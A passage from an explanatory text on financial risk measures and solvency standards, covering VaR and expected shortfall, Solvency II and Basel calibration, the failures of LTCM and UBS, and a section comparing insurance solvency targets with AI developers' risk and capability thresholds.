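In 2011 the statistician Tilmann Gneiting pointed out that ES is not elicitable. A quantity is elicitable if there is a scoring rule that gives forecasters the best average score for reporting its true value. VaR has such a rule. For a 95% VaR, a forecaster gets one penalty point for every pound the loss falls below the forecast and 19 for every pound it rises above it. The average penalty is smallest when the loss has a 5% chance of exceeding the forecast, which is the definition of the 95% VaR. A supervisor can therefore rank two banks' VaR forecasts by their average penalties.

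No such rule exists for ES, as the bond shows. The bond and a position that is certain to lose 80 both have a 95% ES of 80, so a valid rule would make 80 the best forecast for each. If a coin toss decides which of the two an investor gets, the average penalty for any forecast is halfway between its penalties for the two positions, so 80 would still be the best forecast. But the worst 5% of cases now consist of 2% with a loss of 100 and 3% with a loss of 80, so the true ES is 88.

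ES can still be backtested, though some concluded otherwise, because checking one model does not require a scoring rule, as comparing two forecasts does. Carlo Acerbi and Balázs Székely proposed tests in 2014 that compare the losses beyond a bank's VaR with the ES it had forecast. Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel then proved that VaR and ES are elicitable as a pair, so a scoring rule can rank banks that report both. The Basel Committee chose a simpler approach and kept counting VaR exceedances, using ES only to set capital.

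That leaves the size of the worst losses largely untested. The shortage of data is a more serious obstacle than ES's lack of elicitability. The worst 2.5% of a year's trading days is only about six days, and with heavy tails, the average of six losses can be far from the true ES.

### Fitting the tail

No one can observe either measure directly, so a bank has to choose a distribution of losses, and both measures depend on that choice. The table compares the exponential and Pareto distributions from the discussion of ruin, both with a mean of 1.

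| Level | VaR, exponential | VaR, Pareto | ES, exponential | ES, Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.9 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 9.0 | 5.6 | 19.0 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 30.6 | 7.9 | 62.2 |

The exponential and Pareto distributions have similar 95% VaRs, but the Pareto's 99.9% ES is almost eight times as large. Past losses may not show an analyst which distribution is right. If the true distribution is Pareto, a sample of 50 losses has about a 66% chance of containing none above 10, and the analyst might then reasonably choose the exponential. ES is more sensitive than VaR to this mistake because it averages over the part of the distribution with the fewest observations.

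A longer record helps, but old data may describe a market that no longer exists. In 1996 the Basle Committee noted that a short observation period during a calm spell could produce a very low estimate of risk, while a long one responds slowly when conditions change. It set a minimum of one year.

Assumptions about whether defaults are related also affect measured risk. If each bond still has a 4% chance of default but the chance that both default is 2% instead of 0.16%, the pair's 95% ES rises from 103 to 140, while its 95% VaR stays at 100.

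An event missing from both the data and the model affects neither measure. Suppose an investor has watched one of these bonds for 20 years and estimates its yearly chance of default from that record alone. If the true chance is 4%, there is a 44% probability that the investor has seen no default and would put both the VaR and the ES at zero.

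## Choosing how small a chance of insolvency to allow

To turn VaR or ES into a capital requirement, regulators have to pick a confidence level. This choice determines the solvency standard, which is the yearly probability of insolvency that the rule aims to allow. Solvency II sets it at 0.5% for insurers, and Basel II set it at 0.1% for banks' losses on loans. Switzerland uses ES for its insurers, and the United States attaches no single probability to its insurance rules.

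### Four standards

Under the European Union's Solvency II Directive, the one-year 99.5% requirement must reflect each insurer's own risks and the effects of reinsurance and diversification.

The Swiss test uses the 99% expected shortfall (ES) over one year. According to *Swiss Solvency Test (SST)*, a page from the Swiss financial regulator FINMA, insurers value their assets and liabilities at market prices, model how those values could change over a year, and must hold more capital than the resulting target. FINMA (2008) specifies that the target also includes a risk margin, which is roughly what another insurer would charge to take over the policies.

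Basel II uses a 99.9% VaR over one year for loans, minus the expected loss.

The table applies the three measures to the same yearly losses. The normal distribution has a standard deviation of 1. The exponential and Pareto distributions are the ones used earlier, both with a mean of 1.

| Measure | Normal | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% VaR (Solvency II) | 2.6 | 5.3 | 13.1 |
| 99% ES (Switzerland) | 2.7 | 5.6 | 19.0 |
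| 99.9% VaR (Basel II, loans) | 3.1 | 6.9 | 30.6 |

The Swiss measure is about 3% higher than the European one for normal losses and 45% higher for Pareto losses. An insurer that holds capital exactly equal to the 99% ES has about a 0.4% chance of insolvency if its losses are normal and a 0.25% chance if they are Pareto. The Swiss standard therefore allows a smaller chance of insolvency when the tail of losses is heavier.

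The confidence level is only one of the choices behind a capital requirement. Basel II's formula estimates how many loans of a given type would default in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse. For loans with a 1% chance of default in an average year, it estimates that about 14% would default in the very bad year if they were made to large companies, but only 4% if they were credit card debts. The estimates differ because the formula assumes that card defaults depend less on the state of the economy.

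If the bank loses 45% of each defaulted loan, it needs about £5.90 of capital per £100 lent to the companies for one year and £1.40 per £100 of card debt. Lowering the confidence level from 99.9% to 99.5%, which means allowing one failure in 200 years instead of one in 1,000, would cut the £5.90 to about £3.70. The assumption about how closely defaults move together therefore matters more here than the choice of confidence level.

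The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) acknowledges that the 99.9% confidence level might seem rather high, and gives two reasons for it. Some of the funds that counted as capital absorb losses less well than shareholders' money, and banks might make errors in estimating the inputs. Because the committee chose a strict figure partly to allow for those errors, 0.1% is not a forecast of how often banks fail.

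The American capital rules for insurers, called risk-based capital (RBC), date from the 1990s. Their formulas assign a charge to each main risk and combine the charges into a minimum amount of capital. It was unclear what level of safety this minimum represented, so the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate their rules, asked actuaries to investigate. The American Academy of Actuaries (2011) reported on what safety levels, if any, the designers of the original formulas had intended.

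The question is still open. Mondaq's *NAIC proposes new guidelines for future RBC rule changes* describes a proposed principle of "equal capital for equal risk", under which charges for different risks would use consistent probabilities and time horizons. The American Council of Life Insurers, a trade association, warned that changes to risk-based capital (RBC) could make some products harder to buy, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC gets pushback on fast-track effort to add 'rigor'*.

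### Where 99.5% came from

Credit ratings strongly influenced the choice of 99.5%. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment report Solvency II* (2007) relies on a study by the accounting firm KPMG, which found that a 0.5% chance of ruin within a year roughly matched a BBB rating for an insurer. Standard & Poor's, a rating agency, gave that rating to insurers with 100% to 125% of the capital it considered necessary. Insurers with 125% to 150% got an A, and those with less than 100% got BB, which the agency described as "vulnerable".

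The Commission had put 0.5% into its plans in July 2005 as a working hypothesis, and then considered a stricter and a looser standard. The stricter one would in effect have required every insurer to have an A rating, which would have protected policyholders better but raised costs and made European insurers less competitive abroad. The looser one would have helped the industry but protected policyholders less. The report scores each option with zero, one or two plus signs against goals such as policyholder protection and competitiveness, and 0.5% gave the best balance.

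A trial in 2006 also showed that European insurers as a whole already held enough capital to meet the standard, though some small ones would have to raise more. For non-life insurers, the new requirement was nominally 2.5 to 4.5 times the old one, but much of the increase disappeared once the trial allowed for changes in how insurers valued their assets and debts. The standard was therefore a compromise between safety and cost, set at a level that most firms already met.

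The Commission chose VaR over ES for similar reasons. It thought ES was better in theory but costly and hard to implement, with a greater risk of modelling errors. Insurers with their own models may use another measure if it protects policyholders equally well.

The IAIS's capital standard for large cross-border insurers has the same target, a 0.5% chance of insolvency over one year. The IAIS's *Insurance Capital Standard Calibration document* (2024) shows how much judgement it takes to estimate such rare outcomes. To estimate how far death rates might rise above expectations, the IAIS collected about ten years of data from insurers, assumed a normal distribution, and multiplied the standard deviation by 2.58 to get the 99.5th percentile.

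For Japan this gave a rise of 6%, which the IAIS increased to 10% as a margin for prudence. The Chinese data gave a range of 13% to 27%, and the IAIS chose 15%. Insurers in the United States and Canada supplied too little historical data, so the IAIS used 12.5%, as it did for other developed markets. For some types of disability cover, only one insurance group could supply ten years of data, and the IAIS took the figures from Solvency II.

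Ten years of data have only a 5% chance of including a one-in-200-year event, so estimates of the tail depend almost entirely on the assumed distribution. The United States will not use these calculations. Its method adds up the capital requirements of a group's individual companies, and the IAIS (2024) concluded that this provides a basis for implementing the standard if it is at least as prudent. That is hard to judge because the American rules don't specify a probability of insolvency.

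Writing a numerical standard into law gives supervisors something to check the detailed rules against. For example, the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, argued that the interest-rate shocks in Solvency II were too mild to meet the directive's 99.5% standard and strongly advised changing them, according to Milliman's *Solvency II 2020 Review SCR Standard Formula*.

### What 0.5% a year adds up to

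A small yearly chance of insolvency adds up over the decades that some insurance policies last. If an insurer starts every year with exactly the capital required to keep that chance at 0.5%, and each year's result is independent of the others, its chance of failing at some point in 40 years is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18%.

| Yearly chance of insolvency | Over 10 years | Over 40 years | Over 100 years |
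|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 39.4% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.9% | 9.5% |

To keep the chance of failure at 0.5% over 40 years, the yearly chance would have to be about one in 8,000. Most insurers hold more than the minimum and can raise money or cut their risks after a bad year, so 18% overstates the risk for a typical firm. But an insurer that makes the same mistake year after year faces a higher risk than the table implies.

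In a market of 200 insurers, each with a 0.5% chance of failing in a given year, one fails per year on average. If the failures are independent, there is a 37% chance that none fails in a given year and an 8% chance that three or more do. The Commission described its standard both as one insurer failing every 200 years and as one insurer in 200 failing every year.

The two descriptions give the same average failure rate, but the failures need not be spread evenly. Suppose a market has 200 insurers, which fail only in a crisis that comes once in 40 years and destroys a fifth of them. Each insurer's yearly chance of failure is still 0.5% (1/40 × 1/5), but the market goes decades without a failure and then loses 40 insurers in one crisis. Solvency II's standard applies to each insurer separately, so it treats this market as no riskier than one whose failures are spread evenly.

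### Why regulators do not aim for zero

To rule out insolvency from bad loans, a bank would have to hold as much capital as it lends. The Basel Committee concluded that holding capital against an event as unlikely as losing the whole loan portfolio in one year would be "economically inefficient", because the money could fund profitable investments instead. An insurer that covers heavy-tailed risks cannot rule out insolvency at all, since a claim could always exceed its reserve. The Solvency II Directive therefore gives policyholders only "reasonable assurance" of payment.

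Regulators can accept some failures because policyholders need not lose much when an insurer fails. Insurers are less exposed to runs than banks, so a supervisor can usually stop a failing insurer from selling new policies while it continues to pay claims on existing ones. Another insurer may take over the policies. FINMA's fact sheet *The Swiss Solvency Test* (2018) describes the test's protection as "collective and not individual", meaning that the test protects policyholders by keeping insurers well funded.

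A failed insurer usually still has most of the money it needs to pay its policyholders. The American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), which represents companies that sell annuities, claims that these companies seldom fail and still have substantial assets when they do. Annuities pay a regular income for life. Although the ACLI has an interest in making this claim, it fits how capital rules work, since supervisors try to close an insurer before its assets run out.

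Guarantee funds cover some or all of the remaining gap. In the United States, each state has associations that pay a failed insurer's policyholders up to a legal limit and charge the cost to the surviving insurers. Suppose an insurer that owes 1,000 has assets of 980 when the supervisor closes it. If 199 surviving insurers split the missing 20 equally, each pays about 0.1. If 40 such insurers fail together, the gap is 800 and each of the 160 survivors must pay 5, at a time when they have probably lost money themselves. Guarantee funds are therefore much weaker protection in an industry-wide crisis than when a single insurer fails.

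### The ladder of intervention

Solvency II has two capital levels. The Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR) is the capital needed to meet the 99.5% standard. The lower Minimum Capital Requirement (MCR) is meant to correspond to an 85% chance of staying solvent over the year. A simple formula sets the MCR, with a floor of 25% of the SCR and a cap of 45%. If losses are normally distributed, the 85% level is about 40% of the SCR.

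Take an insurer with an SCR of 100 and an MCR of 40:

| Capital | What happens |
|---|---|
| Above 100 | Ordinary supervision |
| Between 40 and 100 | The insurer has two months to submit a recovery plan and normally six months to get back to 100; the supervisor's measures become harsher as capital falls |
| Below 40 | The insurer has one month to submit a short-term plan and three months to get back to 40, or it loses its licence |

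An insurer that falls below the SCR can keep selling policies while it raises money, buys reinsurance or sells risky investments. It may still be quite safe. If the SCR is 100 and losses are normally distributed, an insurer with capital of 70 has about a 3.6% chance of insolvency over the year, and one with capital of 40 has about a 15% chance. The gap between the two levels gives the supervisor time to act while the insurer can still pay its debts.

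The Commission wanted the lower level, the MCR, to be simple because an insurer that loses its licence may go to court. If the MCR depended on a complex model, judges would have to check all the model's assumptions before deciding whether the supervisor had acted lawfully. The directive therefore requires the MCR to be calculated from data that auditors can check.

A strict deadline can do harm after a stock market crash, because many insurers might have to sell shares at the same time to restore their capital, which would push prices down further. The directive therefore lets supervisors extend the recovery period after exceptional falls in the market.

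The American rules also escalate intervention as an insurer's capital falls, although they state no probability of insolvency. State regulators may take over an insurer whose capital falls below a level set by the risk-based capital (RBC) formula, and they must do so at 70% of that level. Such a system needs a quantity that everyone can measure and a rule for what happens when it gets too low, but it can work without a stated chance of failure.

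### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds for AI

A solvency standard is a kind of risk threshold, a limit on the probability of a given harm over a given period. An AI developer might, for example, have to show that its models have less than a one-in-10,000 chance per year of contributing to an attack that kills 1,000 people. A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon, so testers can try to find out whether a model has reached it without estimating how likely an attack is.

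A made-up example shows how the two are related. Suppose ten groups a year try to make such a weapon, and each has a 0.1% chance of success without AI. The chance that at least one succeeds in a year is about 1%. A model that raises each group's chance to 0.5% would raise the yearly risk to about 5%. If safeguards blocked the model's help nine times out of ten, the yearly risk would fall to about 1.4%.

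A capability test measures the model's contribution, the rise from 0.1% to 0.5%, but not how many groups are trying or how often the safeguards fail. With 100 groups, the same model and safeguards would give a yearly risk of about 13%.

Leading developers' safety frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and it limited access to the model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) found that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

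The consequences of crossing a threshold are also less certain than under Solvency II. Anthropic rewrote its safety framework in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Insurance regulators also worried about competition, but they took it into account when they chose the 0.5%, and an insurer whose capital falls below the MCR can't keep its licence by arguing that foreign rivals hold less.

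Developers' proposals for legislation don't contain probabilities either. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, proposes letting the American government block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", without stating how large a risk is significant. Its numbers limit the law to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development.

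OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law the same month. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the blueprint's rules on testing, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term "severe risk", which it never defines. She adds that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control over an AI system or AI's ability to speed up its own development, two of the main risks the blueprint is meant to address.

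The measurement problem is also the main objection to numerical risk thresholds. Without a record of past catastrophes, any estimate would depend on guesses about attackers, safeguards and future models. Two careful analysts' estimates might differ by a factor of 100, and a developer could choose assumptions that put its own estimate under the limit.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) accept much of this objection but still want developers to set risk thresholds. They propose that developers use risk thresholds to set their capability thresholds, then base most decisions about models on the capability thresholds. In the example above, a developer that accepts a yearly risk of 2% could use that figure to work out how much help a model may give, or how reliable the safeguards must be. Regulators could rely on risk thresholds more directly if risk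 estimates improved.

Another reply is that insurance regulators also depend on guesswork. The IAIS filled gaps in its data with expert judgement, and the Basel Committee chose a stricter confidence level because it expected errors. This partly answers the claim that a number is useless unless it is precise. But the IAIS had at least some years of data on how many policyholders died, and an insurer finds out each year whether its assumptions were too optimistic, while an AI developer could be wrong by a factor of 100 for years without any sign of it.

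The stronger argument for stating a number is that a capability threshold already contains a judgement about acceptable risk, and outsiders can't examine that judgement unless the developer states it. A company that allows the release of a model just below its threshold has decided that the remaining danger is tolerable. If it stated the number of attackers it assumes, their chance of success and the failure rate of its safeguards, others could dispute each figure, as EIOPA disputed the interest-rate shocks.

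A yearly limit for AI would need the same conversion as a yearly chance of insolvency. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. If each had a one-in-1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others, the chance of at least one catastrophe within 20 years would be about 10%. Keeping that chance to 0.5% would require a yearly limit of about one in 20,000 for each developer.

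## Why measured tail risk was wrong at Long-Term Capital Management and in 2007–08

Any limit on the chance of a disaster relies on someone's estimate of that chance. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) in 1998, and some of the world's largest banks in 2007–08, lost many times what their own estimates had led them to expect. Three problems explain most of the gap:

- Model error: the model assumes something false, such as that losses follow a normal distribution.
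- A calm sample: the data come from years without a crisis, so they make losses look small and unrelated to each other.
- Endogenous risk: firms create the danger themselves by holding the same positions and then selling them at the same time. The economists Jon Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin coined the term.

Longer records and better-fitting distributions do little about endogenous risk, because it depends on what other firms hold today.

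### LTCM's trades

LTCM began trading in February 1994 under John Meriwether, who had run a bond-trading group at the investment bank Salomon Brothers. His partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1997.

Most of LTCM's trades were bets that the prices of two similar assets would move closer together. *Arbitrage*, MacKenzie's 2006 study, which draws on interviews with the partners and their competitors, gives the example of Royal Dutch and Shell. The two companies split the income of one oil group 60 to 40, so their share prices should have kept a fixed ratio, but in 1997 Royal Dutch shares cost about 8% more than that ratio implied. LTCM bought Shell shares and sold Royal Dutch shares short, meaning it sold borrowed shares and planned to buy them back later. If the oil price fell, the loss on Shell would roughly cancel the gain on Royal Dutch.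 The fund would profit if the gap narrowed and lose if it widened.

Most gaps were much smaller than this, so the fund borrowed heavily to make them worthwhile. In one trade it held a $5 billion position with only $100–125 million of its own capital. In eight months or less it gained $35 million, which was 0.7% of the position but 28% to 35% of the capital.

*Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets (the heads of the US Treasury, the Federal Reserve and two market regulators), puts investors' returns after fees at about 40% in both 1995 and 1996 and slightly less than 20% in 1997. At the end of 1997, LTCM returned $2.7 billion to investors but kept its positions about as large as before. That left $4.8 billion of capital supporting more than $125 billion of assets, a ratio of over 25 to 1,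 so a net loss of less than 4% of the assets would have used up the capital.

### The fund's own estimate of its risk

LTCM measured its risk with VaR, as large banks did, and its partners tried to be cautious. In five years of data, the correlations between its positions were typically 0.1 or lower, but the partners assumed about 0.3. They also raised the volatilities. For example, the gap between American swap rates and government bond yields had varied with a standard deviation of about 0.12 percentage points a year, and they used 0.15 in the model.

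With these margins, the model predicted that the fund's value would have a standard deviation of 14.5% a year, or about 4.2% a month. The actual annual figure before the crisis was 11%, and the partners had told investors to expect 20%. If returns were normally distributed, the fund should have lost more than about 10% of its capital in only one month out of a hundred. That is about $400 million of its capital at the end of July 1998.

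Long-Term Capital Management's partners knew that statistics from ordinary years did not cover disasters, so they also worked out what a stock market crash or an Italian default would do to the fund. They bought what was in effect insurance against an Italian default and set aside cash in case lenders suddenly demanded more collateral.

### August and September 1998

In July 1998 the new owner of Salomon Brothers closed the firm's American arbitrage desk, which held many of the same positions as LTCM. The staff who sold off the desk's positions were not accountable for the losses, so they sold fast, and prices moved against everyone else with the same positions.

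On 17 August Russia defaulted on its rouble debt and let its currency fall. LTCM had little money in Russia, but investors around the world rushed into the safest and most easily sold assets. In most of its trades, LTCM had bought the riskier asset and sold the safer one short. It lost $550 million on 21 August alone. The gap between Royal Dutch and Shell widened to over 17%. Correlations among the fund's positions jumped from 0.1 or less to about 0.7.

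| Date in 1998 | LTCM's capital |
|---|---|
| 1 January | $4.8 billion |
| 31 July | $4.1 billion |
| 31 August | $2.3 billion |
| 23 September | about $0.4 billion |

The August loss was 44% of the fund's capital, or more than ten of the model's monthly standard deviations. The jump in correlations explains only part of it. LTCM had 13 major positions. If they were equal, raising the correlation between them from 0.3 to 0.7 would increase the portfolio's standard deviation by about 43%. The August loss would still have been about seven standard deviations, so the individual positions must also have moved much further than the model allowed.

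In September LTCM's lenders and trading partners demanded more collateral. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York feared that a default would make dozens of firms sell at once, so it brought the fund's largest creditors together. On 23 September fourteen of them agreed to invest about $3.6 billion for 90% of the fund. The previous owners, who had lost about $4.4 billion since January, kept 10%.

If LTCM had kept the $2.7 billion it returned in 1997 and still lost as much as it did, it would have had about $3.1 billion left. The partners had judged, using their own estimate of risk, that the fund did not need the $2.7 billion.

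### Imitation

The usual explanation for LTCM's losses is the flight to safe assets after the Russian default. MacKenzie argues that imitation made them worse. LTCM's profits had led other hedge funds and banks to copy its trades, until many firms held overlapping parts of one enormous portfolio. When some of them sold, prices across the portfolio moved against the rest, who then had to sell as well.

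He tests this idea on cases where the two explanations lead to different predictions, such as the swap spread. This is the difference between the fixed interest rate in a swap (a contract to exchange fixed for variable interest payments) and the yield on a government bond. A flight to safety should widen the spread in every country. Forced selling by LTCM's imitators should widen it where LTCM had bet that it would narrow, and hold it down where LTCM had bet that it would widen. The figures are averages in hundredths of a percentage point.

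| Country | LTCM's bet | June–July 1998 | September 1998 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Spread narrows | 52 | 92 | 40 |
| United States | Spread narrows | 41 | 64 | 23 |
| Japan | Neutral | 34 | 41 | 7 |
| France | Spread widens | 17 | 23 | 6 |

MacKenzie had price data for nine of the 13 major positions. All nine fit the imitation story, and five do not fit a simple flight to safety. Bonds that paid out unless a hurricane struck fell 20% in price on 2 September, when news of LTCM's losses spread, although hurricanes had become no more likely. LTCM owned some of these bonds, and traders expected it to sell them.

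Investors fled to safety again after the attacks of 11 September 2001. By then the partners had a smaller fund with similar trades and less borrowing, and it roughly broke even that month. MacKenzie's interviewees guessed that the money in such trades across the market was perhaps a tenth of what it had been in 1998. This comparison cannot separate the effects of fewer imitators and less borrowing. The price data also came from the partners' new fund, and they had reason to prefer blaming imitation over their own judgement. Still, the differences between countries are hard to explain without imitation.

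### The margin spiral

Rules for controlling risk can make many firms sell together. Suppose ten banks each hold £100 million of the same bond, whose daily price changes have a standard deviation of 1%. Each bank's one-day 99% VaR is £2.33 million, and its VaR limit is £2.5 million. After the price falls, the banks raise their estimate of the standard deviation to 1.5%. Each bank can now hold only about £72 million, so together they must sell about £280 million. If those sales push the standard deviation to 2%, each bank can hold only about £54 million, and together they must sell another £180 million.

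Each bank followed its rules, and its VaR may have been accurate for a market in which nobody else had to sell. The calculation left out the sales that banks would make to stay within their limits.

A lender might advance $98 million against bonds worth $100 million, so a fund can hold them with $2 million of its own money. If the bonds lose 1% of their value, the fund has $1 million left, enough to support only $50 million of bonds. If the lender also becomes nervous and requires the fund to put up 4% instead of 2%, the fund can keep only $25 million. The 1% fall in price and the stricter terms together force it to sell about three quarters of its holding.

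LTCM had sold long-term options on stock market indices, and the collateral it owed depended on their current price. Because these options traded so little, its trading partners could choose from a wide range of plausible prices. They chose prices that made LTCM pay more, since they would keep the collateral if it failed. These payments cost the fund about $1 billion in September 1998, nearly half of that month's losses.

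How much VaR limits contributed in 1998 is uncertain. One trader told MacKenzie that managers at some banks had ordered desks to close positions when they reached their limits. Bank supervisors had given VaR a larger role since 1996, but Philippe Jorion, who wrote a standard textbook on VaR, disputes that this change mattered. Many firms sold for simpler reasons. A British bank gave up a trade that would probably have paid off because its managers disliked the losses along the way, and hedge funds expected their investors to withdraw money. Any rule or habit that makes firms sell after a loss can start the same spiral.

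### Twenty-five standard deviations

By August 2007 a large hedge fund run by Goldman Sachs had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year. David Viniar, the bank's chief financial officer, explained that the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008), in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, calculated how rare large losses would be if losses were normally distributed. A loss of five standard deviations would be expected on one day in about 14,000 years, a loss of eight less than once in the history of the universe, and a loss of 25 once in about 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years. They invited investors to decide whether Goldman had been incredibly unlucky or just incompetent.

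More likely, the standard deviation was wrong. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails (2020)* argues this about LTCM, some of whose partners described their losses as a "10 sigma" event. Suppose an analyst gives the normal distribution odds of a billion to one against a heavy-tailed alternative, under which such a loss happens on one day in a million. After one loss of ten standard deviations, she should put the chance that the normal distribution is right at less than one in 100 million.

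Assuming heavier tails can make a very large difference to how often extreme losses are expected, although Dowd and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that moving the decimal point a hundred places would make no practical difference. If daily returns follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common heavy-tailed model of share prices, a loss of 25 standard deviations happens about once in 300 years.

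Estimating volatility from a calm period can explain several 25-standard-deviation days in a row, which heavy tails alone cannot. If the market had become 15 times as volatile as Goldman estimated, each loss would have been about 1.7 true standard deviations, and a loss at least that large happens on about one day in 21. Steady selling by other investors could then have produced several in a row.

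Dropping the normal distribution does not give a usable number either. *Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) fits a normal distribution to eight years of daily changes in the Dow Jones index of American shares, ending in 2022, and gets a standard deviation of about 1.2%. A one-day loss of 15% would be almost 13 standard deviations and should never happen. The paper instead proposes an upper limit on the probability that doesn't require choosing a distribution. Cantelli's inequality, a classical limit of this kind, shows only that such a loss happens on at most one day in 161. A range from never to once every eight months is too wide for setting a bank's capital.

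### UBS

The Swiss bank UBS lost more on American mortgages than most of its competitors, writing down its investments by about $42.8 billion between the start of 2007 and the middle of 2008. In April 2008 it published a shareholder report on the causes, prepared by its lawyers and internal auditors with outside firms, according to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*. The internal auditors had not warned of the danger beforehand, so outside confirmation matters. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), which summarizes the regulator's own investigation, confirmed the report's findings in all relevant respects.

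About half of the loss came from one product, the collateralized debt obligation (CDO). A CDO pools bonds, in this case mostly ones backed by risky home loans, and pays its investors in a fixed order. "Super senior" investors are paid first, so rating agencies rated their shares AAA, the top rating. These shares paid little interest and were hard to sell, and UBS kept many of those it created. By the summer of 2007 it held about $50 billion of them, which it later wrote down by $21.7 billion.

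UBS's VaR model treated these holdings as adding no risk because of their rating, so they needed little capital and did not appear in the main internal risk reports. UBS also hedged some of them with contracts that covered losses only up to 2% to 4% of the holdings' value, then left the hedged holdings out of the totals it gave to senior managers. Even if such contracts had covered the whole $50 billion, they would have paid at most $2 billion.

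The models wrongly treated a AAA-rated CDO like a AAA-rated government bond. Super senior investors lose money only after losses have wiped out everyone below them, but that can happen suddenly when house prices fall across a whole country. Like the VaR figures, the stress tests relied on past data, and UBS had rejected harsher assumptions as unrealistic.

Crowding made the error worse. UBS believed that it could sell the $50 billion quickly if it had to. But other large banks, including Merrill Lynch and Citigroup, had kept the same kind of holdings, so the likeliest buyers already owned too many. UBS had also bought protection from specialist insurers, whose own finances would weaken if the CDOs lost value. (The insurer AIG had sold similar protection to other banks.)

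In early 2008 UBS removed American mortgages from its VaR calculation, explaining that VaR did not adequately measure positions the bank could not easily sell. Its ten-day VaR fell from SFr665 million to SFr306 million, according to *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue*, a news report from the time. UBS's losses exceeded VaR on 11 days that quarter. Supervisors presume that a model is faulty if this happens on ten days in a year.

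### Were the tools wrong, or the people using them?

Defenders of VaR reply that these firms used it badly. Jorion (2009), in *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis*, points out that even flawless risk management cannot prevent big losses, which can come from business decisions or bad luck. He still finds serious deficiencies in the models. He argues that some firms neglected risks they knew about, such as errors in their models or the difficulty of selling in a crisis. For 2008, he mostly blames changes in regulation and market structure that no model had predicted.

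UBS fits the first part of this defence, because it could have capped the size of its CDO holdings without better statistics. Managers discussed firm limits on the balance sheet from 2005, rejected them in March 2007 and introduced them only that summer, when some competitors had already been cutting back for months. The bank's own analysts were warning about risky mortgages while its traders were asking for higher limits, according to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, a press summary of the shareholder report. Deliberately understating risk is a separate problem with banks' own models, and the regulator found no sign of it at UBS.

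UBS had not misapplied VaR in any way that its supervisors would have noticed. Treating its CDOs as nearly riskless was normal international practice, and the rules let the bank hold little capital against them. If a tool produces wrong results when most large banks use it as approved, using it carefully is not enough.

LTCM's risk measurement is harder to defend. Jorion (2000), in *Risk management lessons from Long‐Term Capital Management*, concludes that the fund badly underestimated its risk because it relied on a short history and concentrated its bets. The President's Working Group similarly found that the fund had invested around the world but mostly bet that price gaps would narrow. A longer record that included the 1987 crash would have shown that such gaps can all widen together, but it could not have included the many imitators LTCM had attracted since 1994.

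### How an estimate changes what it measures

Jorion also notes that LTCM used the same estimates to choose its positions and to measure their risk. Suppose a fund can choose from 100 trades that all have a true volatility of 10% a year. In a few years of data, some will have a measured volatility of 7% by chance. If the fund picks those and borrows until its measured volatility is 14%, its true volatility is 20%. This can happen even if the estimates are unbiased on average, because the fund selects the ones that are too low.

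A low estimate of risk also attracts more money. LTCM's steady returns drew imitators, whose buying at first helped close the price gaps and made the trades look even safer. UBS accumulated $50 billion of CDOs because its model assigned almost no cost to holding more. In both cases, positions grew largest where estimated risk was lowest, and their size was one reason they became dangerous.

Estimates of AI risk could go wrong in the same way. If a developer estimates a low risk of misuse and therefore releases a model more widely, more people can try to misuse it, and the original estimate no longer applies. Companies that rely on the same model could also suffer the same failure at once.

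Anyone who uses a tail estimate therefore needs a limit that does not depend on it, such as a cap on a firm's total holdings. Knowing how many others rely on similar estimates also helps. LTCM could not see its competitors' positions, and its lenders saw only their own dealings with it. In 1999 the President's Working Group recommended that hedge funds publish more information about themselves, but it left lenders mainly responsible for limiting the funds' borrowing.

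## Banks' own risk models and the leverage ratio

The leverage ratio divides a bank's capital by its total exposure (its loans, securities and some of its commitments), regardless of how risky each item is. A minimum ratio limits a bank's total holdings, which UBS failed to do before 2007. The Basel Committee first added a leverage ratio to the international rules in 2010. From 1988 until then, a bank's required capital depended on how risky its assets appeared to be, and from 2007 the largest banks could estimate much of that risk themselves.

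### From fixed buckets to internal models

Basel I sorted assets into five groups, each with a risk weight, which is the fraction of an asset's value that counts when a bank computes its required capital. The weight was 0% for debt of rich countries' governments, 10% for claims on some public bodies, 20% for claims on banks, 50% for mortgages and 100% for loans to companies. A bank had to hold capital of 8% of its risk-weighted assets, so £100 lent to a company required £8 and a £100 mortgage required £4.

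These buckets treated a loan to a strong company like a loan to a weak one. The weak company paid more interest and the loan needed no more capital, so banks had a reason to prefer it. Basel II kept a standardized approach with fixed weights, but it also let banks apply to use internal models. A bank with approval feeds four numbers into the credit formula:

- the probability that the borrower defaults within a year
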